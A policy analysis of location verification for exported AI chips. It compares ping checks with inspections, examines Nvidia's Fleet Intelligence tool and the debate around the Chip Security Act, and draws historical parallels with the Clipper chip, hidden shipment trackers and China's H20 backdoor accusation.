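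There is no longer serious doubt that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but how often the check gives the wrong answer is much less clear. IAPS reports a successful prototype on Nvidia's H100 but calls the prototype rudimentary and gives neither its design nor its accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test to locate a rented cloud machine that contained a GPU. The researchers measured round-trip times from points with published coordinates and drew a circle around each point, using the speed of light to set the radius. They then checked which of 12 data-centre locations fitted the measurements. The method accepted the true site and rejected 9 of 11 decoys around the world, leaving two false locations possible. The researchers timed responses from the machine rather than from a signing key inside the GPU, so the result depends on separate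 evidence that the GPU was in that machine.

One of the 169 measuring points that responded was registered in the wrong place. It reported a reply in under a millisecond from a location too distant for that to be physically possible. The researchers discarded it because it disagreed with the rest. In an enforcement system, a landmark server with a wrong address might place an honest owner's chip in the wrong country or clear a chip that had gone missing. Auditors would need to verify where the servers are as well as what software they run.

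The best error rates come from older work on ordinary web servers. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes a system that surrounds each claimed location with three measuring computers. It compares the delays to the server with the delays between the computers themselves, which partly corrects for the state of the local network. In a pilot of about 200 trials, half with true claims and half with false ones, the system accepted no false claims and rejected 2.4% of the true ones. Because the pilot included only about 100 false claims, the system could still accept up to about 3% of false claims in practice. Smugglers with millions of dollars at stake would also presumably try harder than the false claimants in a pilot.

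False rejections matter more at scale. If 2.4% of honest chips failed, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would raise 2,400 false alarms. Chips in the same building share a connection, so the alarms might come a whole site at a time, which would mean fewer investigations but more disruption for each owner. Repeated measurements would clear many of the alarms. But a rate measured on web servers may not apply to AI chips, so a regulator would want a trial on exported chips, in the countries concerned, before attaching penalties to the results.

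### How ping checks compare with the alternatives

The most thorough comparison of tracking methods is *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The paper assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

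IAPS rated many of the same methods, and the two groups mostly agree.

| Method | CSET | IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ping checks | Meets all four criteria | Highly effective, not invasive |
| Physical inspections | Meets all four criteria | Highly effective, invasive |
| Owner sends chips in for inspection | Not secure enough | Highly effective, relatively invasive |
| Video inspections | Not secure enough | Moderately effective, relatively invasive |
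| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Not secure enough | Easy to falsify, for as little as $200 |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough | No rating |

IAPS and CSET differ over having owners send chips in for inspection. IAPS proposes that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office, which is too little time to bring them back from another country. But IAPS acknowledges that embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, which may be why CSET is less impressed with the idea.

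CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of its two preferred methods would find per dollar. Inspections did not beat ping checks in any scenario. The ranking holds under a wide range of assumptions, but all the scenarios share one model, so a mistake in its structure could affect every result. CSET recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections to follow up its leads.

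CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it expected a software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026 IAPS put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmark servers at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. It credits both 2026 figures to the 2024 study, though that study's summary gives only the lower total. The 2024 estimate now seems a better guide to the cost of building a system than to the cost of running one worldwide.

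Another IAPS proposal, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, the same as the lowest estimate for the servers. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if trained staff have to travel abroad. The cost of inspections also rises with the number of chips, while a server network can check many more chips without growing much. Ping checks should therefore be clearly cheaper with tens of millions of chips in use, but with one million, which option is cheaper depends on the cost of each inspection.

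The sums are tiny compared with the value of the chips. The "significant shortcomings" that CSET identifies in location verification are stronger reasons for caution, and CSET thinks they have received too little attention. It advises BIS to let companies choose among methods that meet the criteria during a testing period, and to decide only afterwards whether to require a particular one.

### Who would run the servers

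Whoever runs the landmark servers learns where the chips are and produces evidence that could be used to deny an owner future supplies. IAPS would have chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, run the servers, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest one. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

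CSET treats who must report a missing chip as a separate question. It wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and remain responsible for checking that the chip is there, even after it changes hands. Otherwise, each reseller might assume the next owner was doing the reporting. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

The table sets out what each choice of operator would probably mean for a chip's owner.

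| | BIS | Chip designer | Certified third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | BIS officials | The designer, and BIS when it receives reports | The operator, and BIS when it receives reports |
| Who could misuse it? | Officials who want leverage over a foreign company or government | Managers who want to track customers' resales or expansion | Staff or owners who could sell the data |
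| Who could audit the system? | Congress and the Commerce Department's inspector general | Anyone the designer admits, unless BIS sets terms | BIS, plus outside laboratories if the certificate requires it |
| How could an owner contest a false alarm? | By writing to the agency that raised it, with no set procedure | By complaining to a supplier | By a new test and an appeal, if the certificate provides for them |

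BIS would have the clearest public duty, but it would both run the check and decide what followed from a failure. The secrecy rules that cover export enforcement would prevent most outsiders from seeing its error rate. It also lacks the means; IAPS describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. BIS has considered delay-based checks before, though not necessarily running them itself. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier rule under which certain foreign companies could get standing permission to receive chips only if they could show that the chips had stayed in the approved country. The rule named delay-based verification as one way to show this.

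A chip designer could start running the checks soonest because it already controls the keys and the firmware. Nvidia's own tool measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). But a designer earns money from the customers it would have to report, so it has a reason to excuse a failed check by a large buyer, and perhaps a reason to be strict with a buyer who resells chips and undercuts its prices. An owner who suspected either kind of bias would have to dispute the result with the only company that could explain it.

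A third-party operator would not sell chips, but it would still have commercial interests. If exporters choose and pay the operator, it has reason to please them, and if BIS can withdraw its certificate at will, it has reason to please BIS. Some candidates also have a stake in whether checks become compulsory. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and build on existing location technology, which GeoComply sells. A third party would also still depend on the designer for the certificates that prove which keys are genuine.

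Even so, CSET's choice seems the best of the three for accountability, mainly because the government could write conditions into the certificate. It could require an outside security test, a published rate of false alarms, and a limit on how long the operator keeps data. It could also require the operator to show owners the raw times behind a failed check and to repeat the check before reporting the failure. But IAPS notes that no system for accrediting export auditors exists yet, and a certificate without such conditions would just put another company between the owner and BIS.

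A different design would give the operator much less information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could time the signals itself, without revealing its identity to the landmark server. It would then sign a statement that it is in an allowed area and keep the measurement private. This would need secure hardware that so far exists only as a proposal. The chip would also have to authenticate the landmark servers before relying on their timing because, as an engineer points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, someone who controls a private data centre can imitate outside servers.

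### The main objections

**The check could create new security weaknesses.** Its software would run on expensive chips and answer messages from outside, and it could contain mistakes. IAPS recommends a limited interface between the part of the chip that replies and the rest of it, and warns that anyone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the software would only confirm the chip's approximate region, without letting anyone see what models the chip is training or what data it is processing. That answers the charge that a location check is spyware by design, but it does not rule out mistakes in the software.

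The chip's secret key is another weak point. If someone extracted it, a different device could answer in the chip's place, and the timing would then locate that device. The FlexHEG proposal argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising a chip by small physical variations in its hardware instead. Until one of these is in use, a passed check is good evidence that a chip has not been moved through ordinary resale, but weaker evidence if a government laboratory could have extracted its key.

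**The check could expose owners' private information.** CAIS Action Fund says that location checks would collect far less data than chip companies already gather on power use and temperature, and that the Act "does not permit government surveillance". The comparison is fair for the ping itself, because locating a chip to within several hundred kilometres reveals little about an owner who has already declared a site. The surveillance claim is hard to reconcile with the June text, which would let BIS keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user.

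**Some chips are offline.** A bank or defence contractor may have good reasons to keep a data centre off the internet. IAPS also accepts that the method works only after chips are installed and connected, so it would not detect chips diverted during shipping. Owners of offline sites could submit to periodic audits instead, which the Act already allows. For chips in transit, a rule could set a deadline for each chip's first location check.

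Such a deadline works only if someone keeps a registry of which chips should report and when. Without one, BIS cannot tell a diverted chip from one waiting in a warehouse. Since 2024, IAPS has recommended pairing a deadline with a registry. A registry would also give the government much more information about lawful owners, so the best answer to the problem of offline chips strengthens the privacy objection.

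**Smugglers might continue despite location checks.** Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks could deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that the size of the effect is "unknowable". AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues more modestly that even an imperfect check could alert BIS to trouble early, letting it act sooner and raising smugglers' risk of getting caught. This is plausible, but it depends on BIS having people to follow up the alerts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". If BIS cannot investigate the leads it has now, thousands more, many of them false, could slow it down.

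The check would also miss some of the trade that worries US officials. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, uses chips that are where they should be. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Firmware from Nvidia or AMD would not have located chips made to Huawei's own designs.

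## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: a company tool used for government audits

Nvidia deployed a location check before Congress required one. The check is part of Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional tool for customers to monitor their GPUs. In less than a year, it became mandatory for some foreign cloud companies. Nvidia presented the change as its own policy.

### What the software collects

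Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. A small background program, called an agent, runs on each server that contains GPUs and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see the whole fleet on a dashboard. The software can report and record a machine's state but can't change it, so it can't slow down or stop a chip. It is only partly an on-device control because the owner installs the agent like any other program, although it relies on secret keys inside the newer chips.

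Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation, along with data on the server's processor, memory, disks and network (Nvidia, 2026). According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period.

The December announcement described a maintenance tool and did not mention locating chips. It said that Nvidia's GPUs contain no tracking hardware, but this does not rule out tracking them through software. Nvidia separately told Wccftech, a hardware news site, that its "location verification technology" could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and that the company had already demonstrated it in private.

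Nvidia has published the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone read, copy and modify it. Customers can also check what leaves their machines by having the agent write a sample of its output to a file. The service that receives the readings runs on Nvidia's computers, and outsiders can see only its results.

### How much an auditor could rely on it

Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's identity through remote attestation, daily or on demand. When Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, attestation worked only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attestation.

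For those older chips, an auditor would have to rely on what software on the owner's server reports. An owner whose H100s had gone missing could try to modify the agent so that it kept reporting their serial numbers. The public code would make that easier, though a signature from the chip would defeat it. The reports could also be wrong by accident. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record a bug, since fixed, that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which might have looked like fraud in an audit.

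The evidence on location is harder to assess. The tool uses signal delay and other data, but the release notes mention a location field without explaining how the service fills it in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify a building.

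Customers can also use the tool to group machines into "compute zones" by data centre or country. Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, shows that an operator can type in the zone's name when enrolling a machine. An operator could therefore label a server "Singapore" wherever it was, so an auditor would need to see the measured location as well as the label.

Customers can download their inventory as a spreadsheet file, which anyone can edit. A later version of the tool added a report with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the report since it was signed, but not whether the original readings were accurate.

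The tool cannot track a chip once its owner stops cooperating. One command removes a machine from the service, and the machine then stops sending data. An audit may still be useful, because auditors can treat the disappearance as a lead. When the service automatically removes machines that have been offline for a long time, it keeps a record of the removals. But if companies under audit can still choose how long the service stores their data, one with something to hide could choose a short period. Nvidia could prevent this by setting a minimum.

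### From an option to a condition

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out as soon as Nvidia announced the tool that smugglers were unlikely to volunteer for tracking. Nvidia began to address this weakness in autumn 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners.

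The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November went further, because it also applies outside Southeast Asia and to companies that aren't seeking partner status. Nvidia also promised to continue its own visits to customers' sites.

Nvidia did not define "non-US Neocloud providers", its term for the companies affected. The phrase seems to exclude the largest cloud companies and firms that buy chips for their own use. An American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia might be exempt, depending on whether "non-US" refers to the company or the site. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

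It is also unclear what BIS will receive. Nvidia describes a tool that "enables customers to verify" their products, which suggests that customers will produce the evidence and give it to BIS when audited. Nvidia did not specify whether officials would have direct access to the service, how often customers must run checks, or whether Nvidia itself would report a failed check.

Nvidia names no penalty for refusal in the passage on the requirement, but the consequences could still be severe because Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips. If Bloomberg's report is right, a Southeast Asian provider that refused would already have lost its chance of official partner status. A buyer who refused might also wait longer for chips or receive none.

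Other reported conditions suggest how much Nvidia can demand. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a rule that foreign cloud providers must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must name their customers and state each one's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the demand for customer lists and has not published the terms.

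### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, publicly doubted that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were feasible. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him they were. MIT Technology Review's view was that this private assurance went further than anything Nvidia had made public, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

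Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, and Foster, as a co-sponsor of the bill, has an interest in making the industry's objection look insincere. But his account fits what Nvidia was doing at the time. Six days before he spoke to the magazine on 12 November, Tom's Hardware relayed the report that Nvidia was making its own tracking tool a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia.

Both statements could be true. The association speaks for many companies, some of which may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence. It is also much easier to tell a cooperative owner which country a chip is in than to catch an owner trying to deceive the check. Nvidia has shown that it can locate chips for cooperative owners, but when it confirmed the location function to Reuters in December 2025, it would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

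Foster told the magazine that he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

### The November rule and the December hearing

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries, which location checks don't detect. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had settled on a permanent version. Faisal reports that it applied from 19 November.

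The rule requires overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If BIS is using its standard measure, on which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Neither account mentions an on-device check.

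The rule could still make such checks more common. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had to suspend shipments to four of those countries, where data centres now needed licences. Companies that need licences will look for anything that might win approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would readily promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped. If enough applicants made the same offer, BIS might come to expect it. The tool would then be close to compulsory for exports to those countries, even though no regulation required it. The public might not find out, because the law keeps licence applications confidential.

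Three days after Nvidia announced its requirement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. In the November announcement, Huang had said Nvidia was "expanding our compliance programs and safeguards" while working with Congress and the administration. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, opened the session by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security.

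Scott consented to the Chip Security Act the same day. He was not willing to leave the matter to Nvidia, even with its new safeguards.

### Who answers for the tool

Formally, Nvidia ordered this control. Political pressure is obviously part of the explanation, but there is no public BIS order that a court or journalist could examine, and no public record of any official asking Nvidia to impose the requirement.

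Outsiders can inspect more of the design than is usual for a security product. Anyone can study what the agent collects, and customers can compare its code with the data that leaves their servers. Nobody outside Nvidia can similarly inspect how the service estimates a location, but a researcher could test the estimates by enrolling some GPUs at known sites. It would be sensible to do this before BIS relies on them.

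The customer and Nvidia can both read the data, and BIS can see at least what it obtains in an audit. Customers may be more uncomfortable with Nvidia's access than with BIS's. The readings show how busy each GPU is, and Nvidia decides how many more chips each neocloud gets. A company could worry that low utilisation would count against its next order, though there is no evidence that Nvidia uses the data this way. Fleet Intelligence combines location checks with ordinary monitoring, so CAIS Action Fund's reassurance that a location check collects far less than ordinary monitoring does not address this concern. Operators can switch off particular components of the agent, but Nvidia has not announced whether companies under the requirement may send only the data needed for an audit.

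A customer who wants to contest a result can run the identity check again, but if it still fails, they have to dispute it with Nvidia. The company has added some internal oversight, including a board committee on export compliance, announced in November 2026, and a planned chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. These people may well make Nvidia more careful, but they answer to the company, and their job is to keep it out of trouble with the US government. A customer in Malaysia contesting a false alarm would be asking them to act against that interest.

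### Contract terms in place of a published rule

The public loses less than it might seem when a company imposes a control by contract instead of BIS imposing it by rule. Export controls are exempt from the usual duty to consult and from ordinary court review, and BIS put its November rule into effect three days after announcing it. A foreign cloud company would also have had little say in a BIS rule. The Chip Security Act is a better comparison because it would require Commerce to publish proposed regulations and seek comments on them.

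Although the November rule was hurried, it has a numerical limit and a deadline, so a data centre can work out whether it applies and what it must do. Nvidia gave its customers one sentence, which does not define who is covered or, as Voltgrid News points out, give a start date. Nvidia may set out the details in its contracts, but each customer would then know only its own terms and could not tell whether a competitor had got easier ones. Nvidia has also not committed to publishing how many checks fail or how many failures turn out to be mistakes. The June text of the Act would not require BIS to publish these figures either, so the public loses little in this respect.

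The arrangement's main advantage is speed. Nvidia announced its requirement at least a year before the first final rule under the Act would be due. Nvidia can also correct mistakes quickly. Over several releases in 2026, it added signed reports, extended the tool to older chips and fixed the duplicate serial numbers. Detailed regulation of the tool's features would have slowed some of those changes. The tool also comes with source code that outsiders may read, which rules rarely do, and the June text of the Act would not require any.

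But Nvidia can use the same freedom to collect more data, exempt a favoured customer or drop the requirement once Congress loses interest. The Act might limit that freedom, because Commerce could insist on published terms and an outside test of Fleet Intelligence's accuracy before accepting it as one of the Act's security mechanisms. If Commerce accepted the tool as it stands, Nvidia's private terms would become a way to comply with federal law.

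## Secret and suspected controls: the Clipper chip, shipment trackers and the Nvidia H20

Customers who run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence know it is there and can read the code of the part that runs on their own servers. The public has known much less about some other controls. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose purpose was public but whose design was classified. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American investigators had hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers. Two weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had raised the suspicion that Nvidia's H20 chip contained tracking and shutdown functions, but nobody has publicly shown that these functions exist.

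### How the Clipper chip gave police access

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly drew up an alternative, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The White House announced the result, Clipper, on 16 April 1993.

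Clipper relied on key escrow, in which third parties hold a copy of the key to someone's encrypted messages and release it only under set conditions. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, describes the parts of the system. In simplified form, a wiretap would have worked as follows.

1. A secure facility programmed each chip with a serial number and a unique secret key. Two government agencies each kept one half of a copy of that key.
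2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key, and their chips used it to encrypt the conversation with a cipher called Skipjack.
3. The chip also sent a packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's unique key. The chip encrypted the whole packet with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
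4. Police who had intercepted the call used the shared key to read the serial number. They then showed the two agencies their legal authority and received the two halves of the unique key.
5. The police combined the halves, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

The unique key was K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Each half was at least 80 bits long, and the two agencies generated their halves independently, so an official with one half knew nothing about the key. This protected callers from one dishonest agency but not from both acting together, and both key holders, NIST and the Treasury Department, belonged to the executive branch. Once police had the whole key, they could also decrypt that telephone's later calls, and some critics asked what would make them stop when a wiretap order expired.

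### What the invited experts could check

The government kept the Skipjack encryption algorithm and the method of creating the access packet secret. NIST explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that anyone who knew the algorithm could build compatible devices without the escrow feature.

To reassure people who could not examine Skipjack themselves, NIST invited 11 outside experts to do so, and five accepted. They first met on 21 June 1993 and reported on 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that, in the next 30 to 40 years, anyone would break the cipher by trying every key. A Skipjack key had 80 bits, against 56 for the existing federal standard, DES, so an attacker would have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing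 halved every 18 months, an attack on Skipjack would become as cheap as a 1993 attack on DES after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

Anyone who knew the key length could check that calculation. The experts also concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut that avoided trying every key, but outsiders had to take their word for it. The experts themselves depended heavily on the NSA. They had no time for an evaluation on the agency's scale, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran several tests of their own, some on an NSA computer with help from the agency's staff.

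Brickell and colleagues also found that publishing Skipjack would not make encrypted calls easier to break, so keeping it secret did not protect callers. The secrecy protected police access and design techniques that the NSA used in other ciphers.

The experts postponed their verdict on the rest of the system, including key storage and the access packet, because parts of it were still being designed. When critics complained that they had too few details of the escrow system to comment properly, NIST replied in part that independent experts had examined the algorithm, which was true but did not address the complaint about the other parts.

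### A voluntary standard with a large buyer behind it

The Clipper standard, which took effect in March 1994, was voluntary even for federal agencies, and Americans remained free to use other encryption. Officials promoted Clipper through government purchasing. Agencies could now specify escrowed encryption when buying equipment, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of AT&T's Clipper devices at more than $1,000 each. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) says officials hoped these orders would lead to widespread adoption. Export policy added to the pressure because makers of strong encryption needed a special licence to sell it abroad. Blaze recalls that the government offered Clipper as a kind they could export freely.

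Escrow was nominally voluntary, but AT&T recalled its original device, which had no escrow, so customers could no longer buy it. Nvidia's tracking tool was also nominally voluntary, though the company reportedly made it a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia.

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and Kehl and colleagues count two of them as positive. The comments were not a representative sample of public opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them. But a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed Clipper.

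### The flaw, the failure and the release of Skipjack

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, published a way for users to defeat the government's access while keeping the strong encryption. He had never seen the classified design, but the NSA had given him sample cards with a closely related chip and agreed to let him publish his results. The invited experts had seen all of Skipjack, but the weakness was in a part of the system they had not yet evaluated.

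NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly said that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. It added that government researchers had already recognised and accepted that a determined user could disable police access. That may have been a reasonable engineering compromise, but the public learned from an outsider how weak the safeguard was.

Kehl and colleagues call the flaw the "final death blow", but Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because a growing database of keys would have tempted thieves and because Clipper needed special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no cost. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* gives most weight to the industry's argument that key escrow would hold back American technology companies globally. The economic explanations seem stronger, since the government kept proposing other forms of key escrow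 for years after the flaw became public. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with Clipper.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998 for a practical reason, not to settle the old argument about trust. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), companies needed the algorithm to make software compatible with Fortezza, a security card for military computers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier likewise wrote in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) that the NSA wanted a software version of Fortezza and could get one only by declassifying the algorithms. Outside cryptographers started work at once. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) dated their first notes, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, one day after the release and based them on several hours of analysis. They could have started in 1993 if the government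 had not needed secrecy to keep people from using the cipher without escrow.

### Trackers hidden in server shipments

The AI server trackers were more secret, because the public did not know they existed. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) cited two people with direct knowledge who said US authorities had put trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to reach China illegally. Five others in the server supply chain also knew of the practice and said the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, investigators had put large trackers on the boxes of a Dell shipment and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

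According to the sources, BIS typically takes part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes do. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative. Super Micro would not discuss its security practices, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters could not find out how often investigators had used the trackers or when they began.

Placing trackers in shipments dates back to at least 1985, when the US Customs Service used a search warrant to intercept a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and install one. Today export agents sometimes ask a judge for a warrant and sometimes get only administrative approval, permission from within the government. One source told Reuters that a warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal case. Investigators may tell a company that is not a suspect about the tracker and ask for its consent, but they can also act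 without its knowledge.

Secrecy is easier to justify for a shipment tracker than for an on-device control in every chip. A tracker is a separate device that investigators attach to a particular shipment because they suspect somebody, and it stops being useful once the suspect finds it. A location check in every exported chip would apply to owners whom nobody suspects, and it would work even if they knew about it. The case for hiding its existence is therefore weak, although officials might still want to conceal the timing of checks.

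Accountability for the trackers depends heavily on whether the investigation leads to a prosecution. If prosecutors use evidence from a tracker, the defendant can challenge it in court. If the suspicion proves wrong and agents had only administrative approval, a judge may never consider the case, and the buyer may never learn of the tracker. The government could publish yearly totals of trackers, warrants and resulting prosecutions without warning any particular suspect.

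Some of the targets knew about the trackers before the public did. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in an American smuggling case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers with Nvidia H200 chips.

### The accusation against the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, just after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on the chip's sale, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. The regulator told the company to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting material, according to Fortune (2025).

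The regulator's public statement offered two pieces of evidence, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature". Neither shows that the H20 had such functions. The lawmakers were asking for a future requirement, which suggests they did not believe that every chip already met it, and a technology can be ready without being in a given product. The regulator identified no circuit, firmware version or command that anyone else could test.

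The suspicion about location had some basis, since IAPS built a prototype location check on the H100, a chip of the same generation as the H20. But the prototype does not show that Nvidia had secretly installed the necessary software on the H20. The claim about remote shutdown had less support. According to a reader's comment under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement lacked detail.

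Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. Neither its denial nor the regulator's summons could prove whether such backdoors existed.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that the company's chips should never have such functions, whoever asked for them. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres. A kill switch built into the hardware would give hackers a single point from which to shut down many machines, and the owner couldn't remove it. Nvidia compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company also warned that foreign customers would lose trust in American technology.

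The security argument against a switch is strong when the switch is hidden, identical in every chip and impossible for owners to turn off. It is weaker when the design is published, independent laboratories have tested it, and several parties are needed to trigger the switch. Such a switch would still carry risks, but they would differ from those of a secret backdoor, and Nvidia does not distinguish between the two.

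Nvidia also overstates what Clipper shows. It says researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the flaw Blaze published let users escape government access and did not expose their calls. Clipper is better evidence that a mandatory access feature may not work. Nvidia's other point, that Clipper created a central target for attackers, matches Blaze's concern about the database of keys.

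Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. It partly retreated from that standard when it later decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign cloud companies. This does not contradict its denial about the H20, because the tool is not hidden and cannot stop a chip. The Chip Security Act may give foreign buyers another reason to doubt that Nvidia could keep its promise under government pressure, because the act's kill-switch clause does not forbid kill switches.

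### What happened to sales and to the inquiry

Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. China did not announce a formal ban on the chip. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), citing people familiar with the unpublished decision, reported that in September the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Zuhair's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips* then described stricter customs inspections aimed at both chips.

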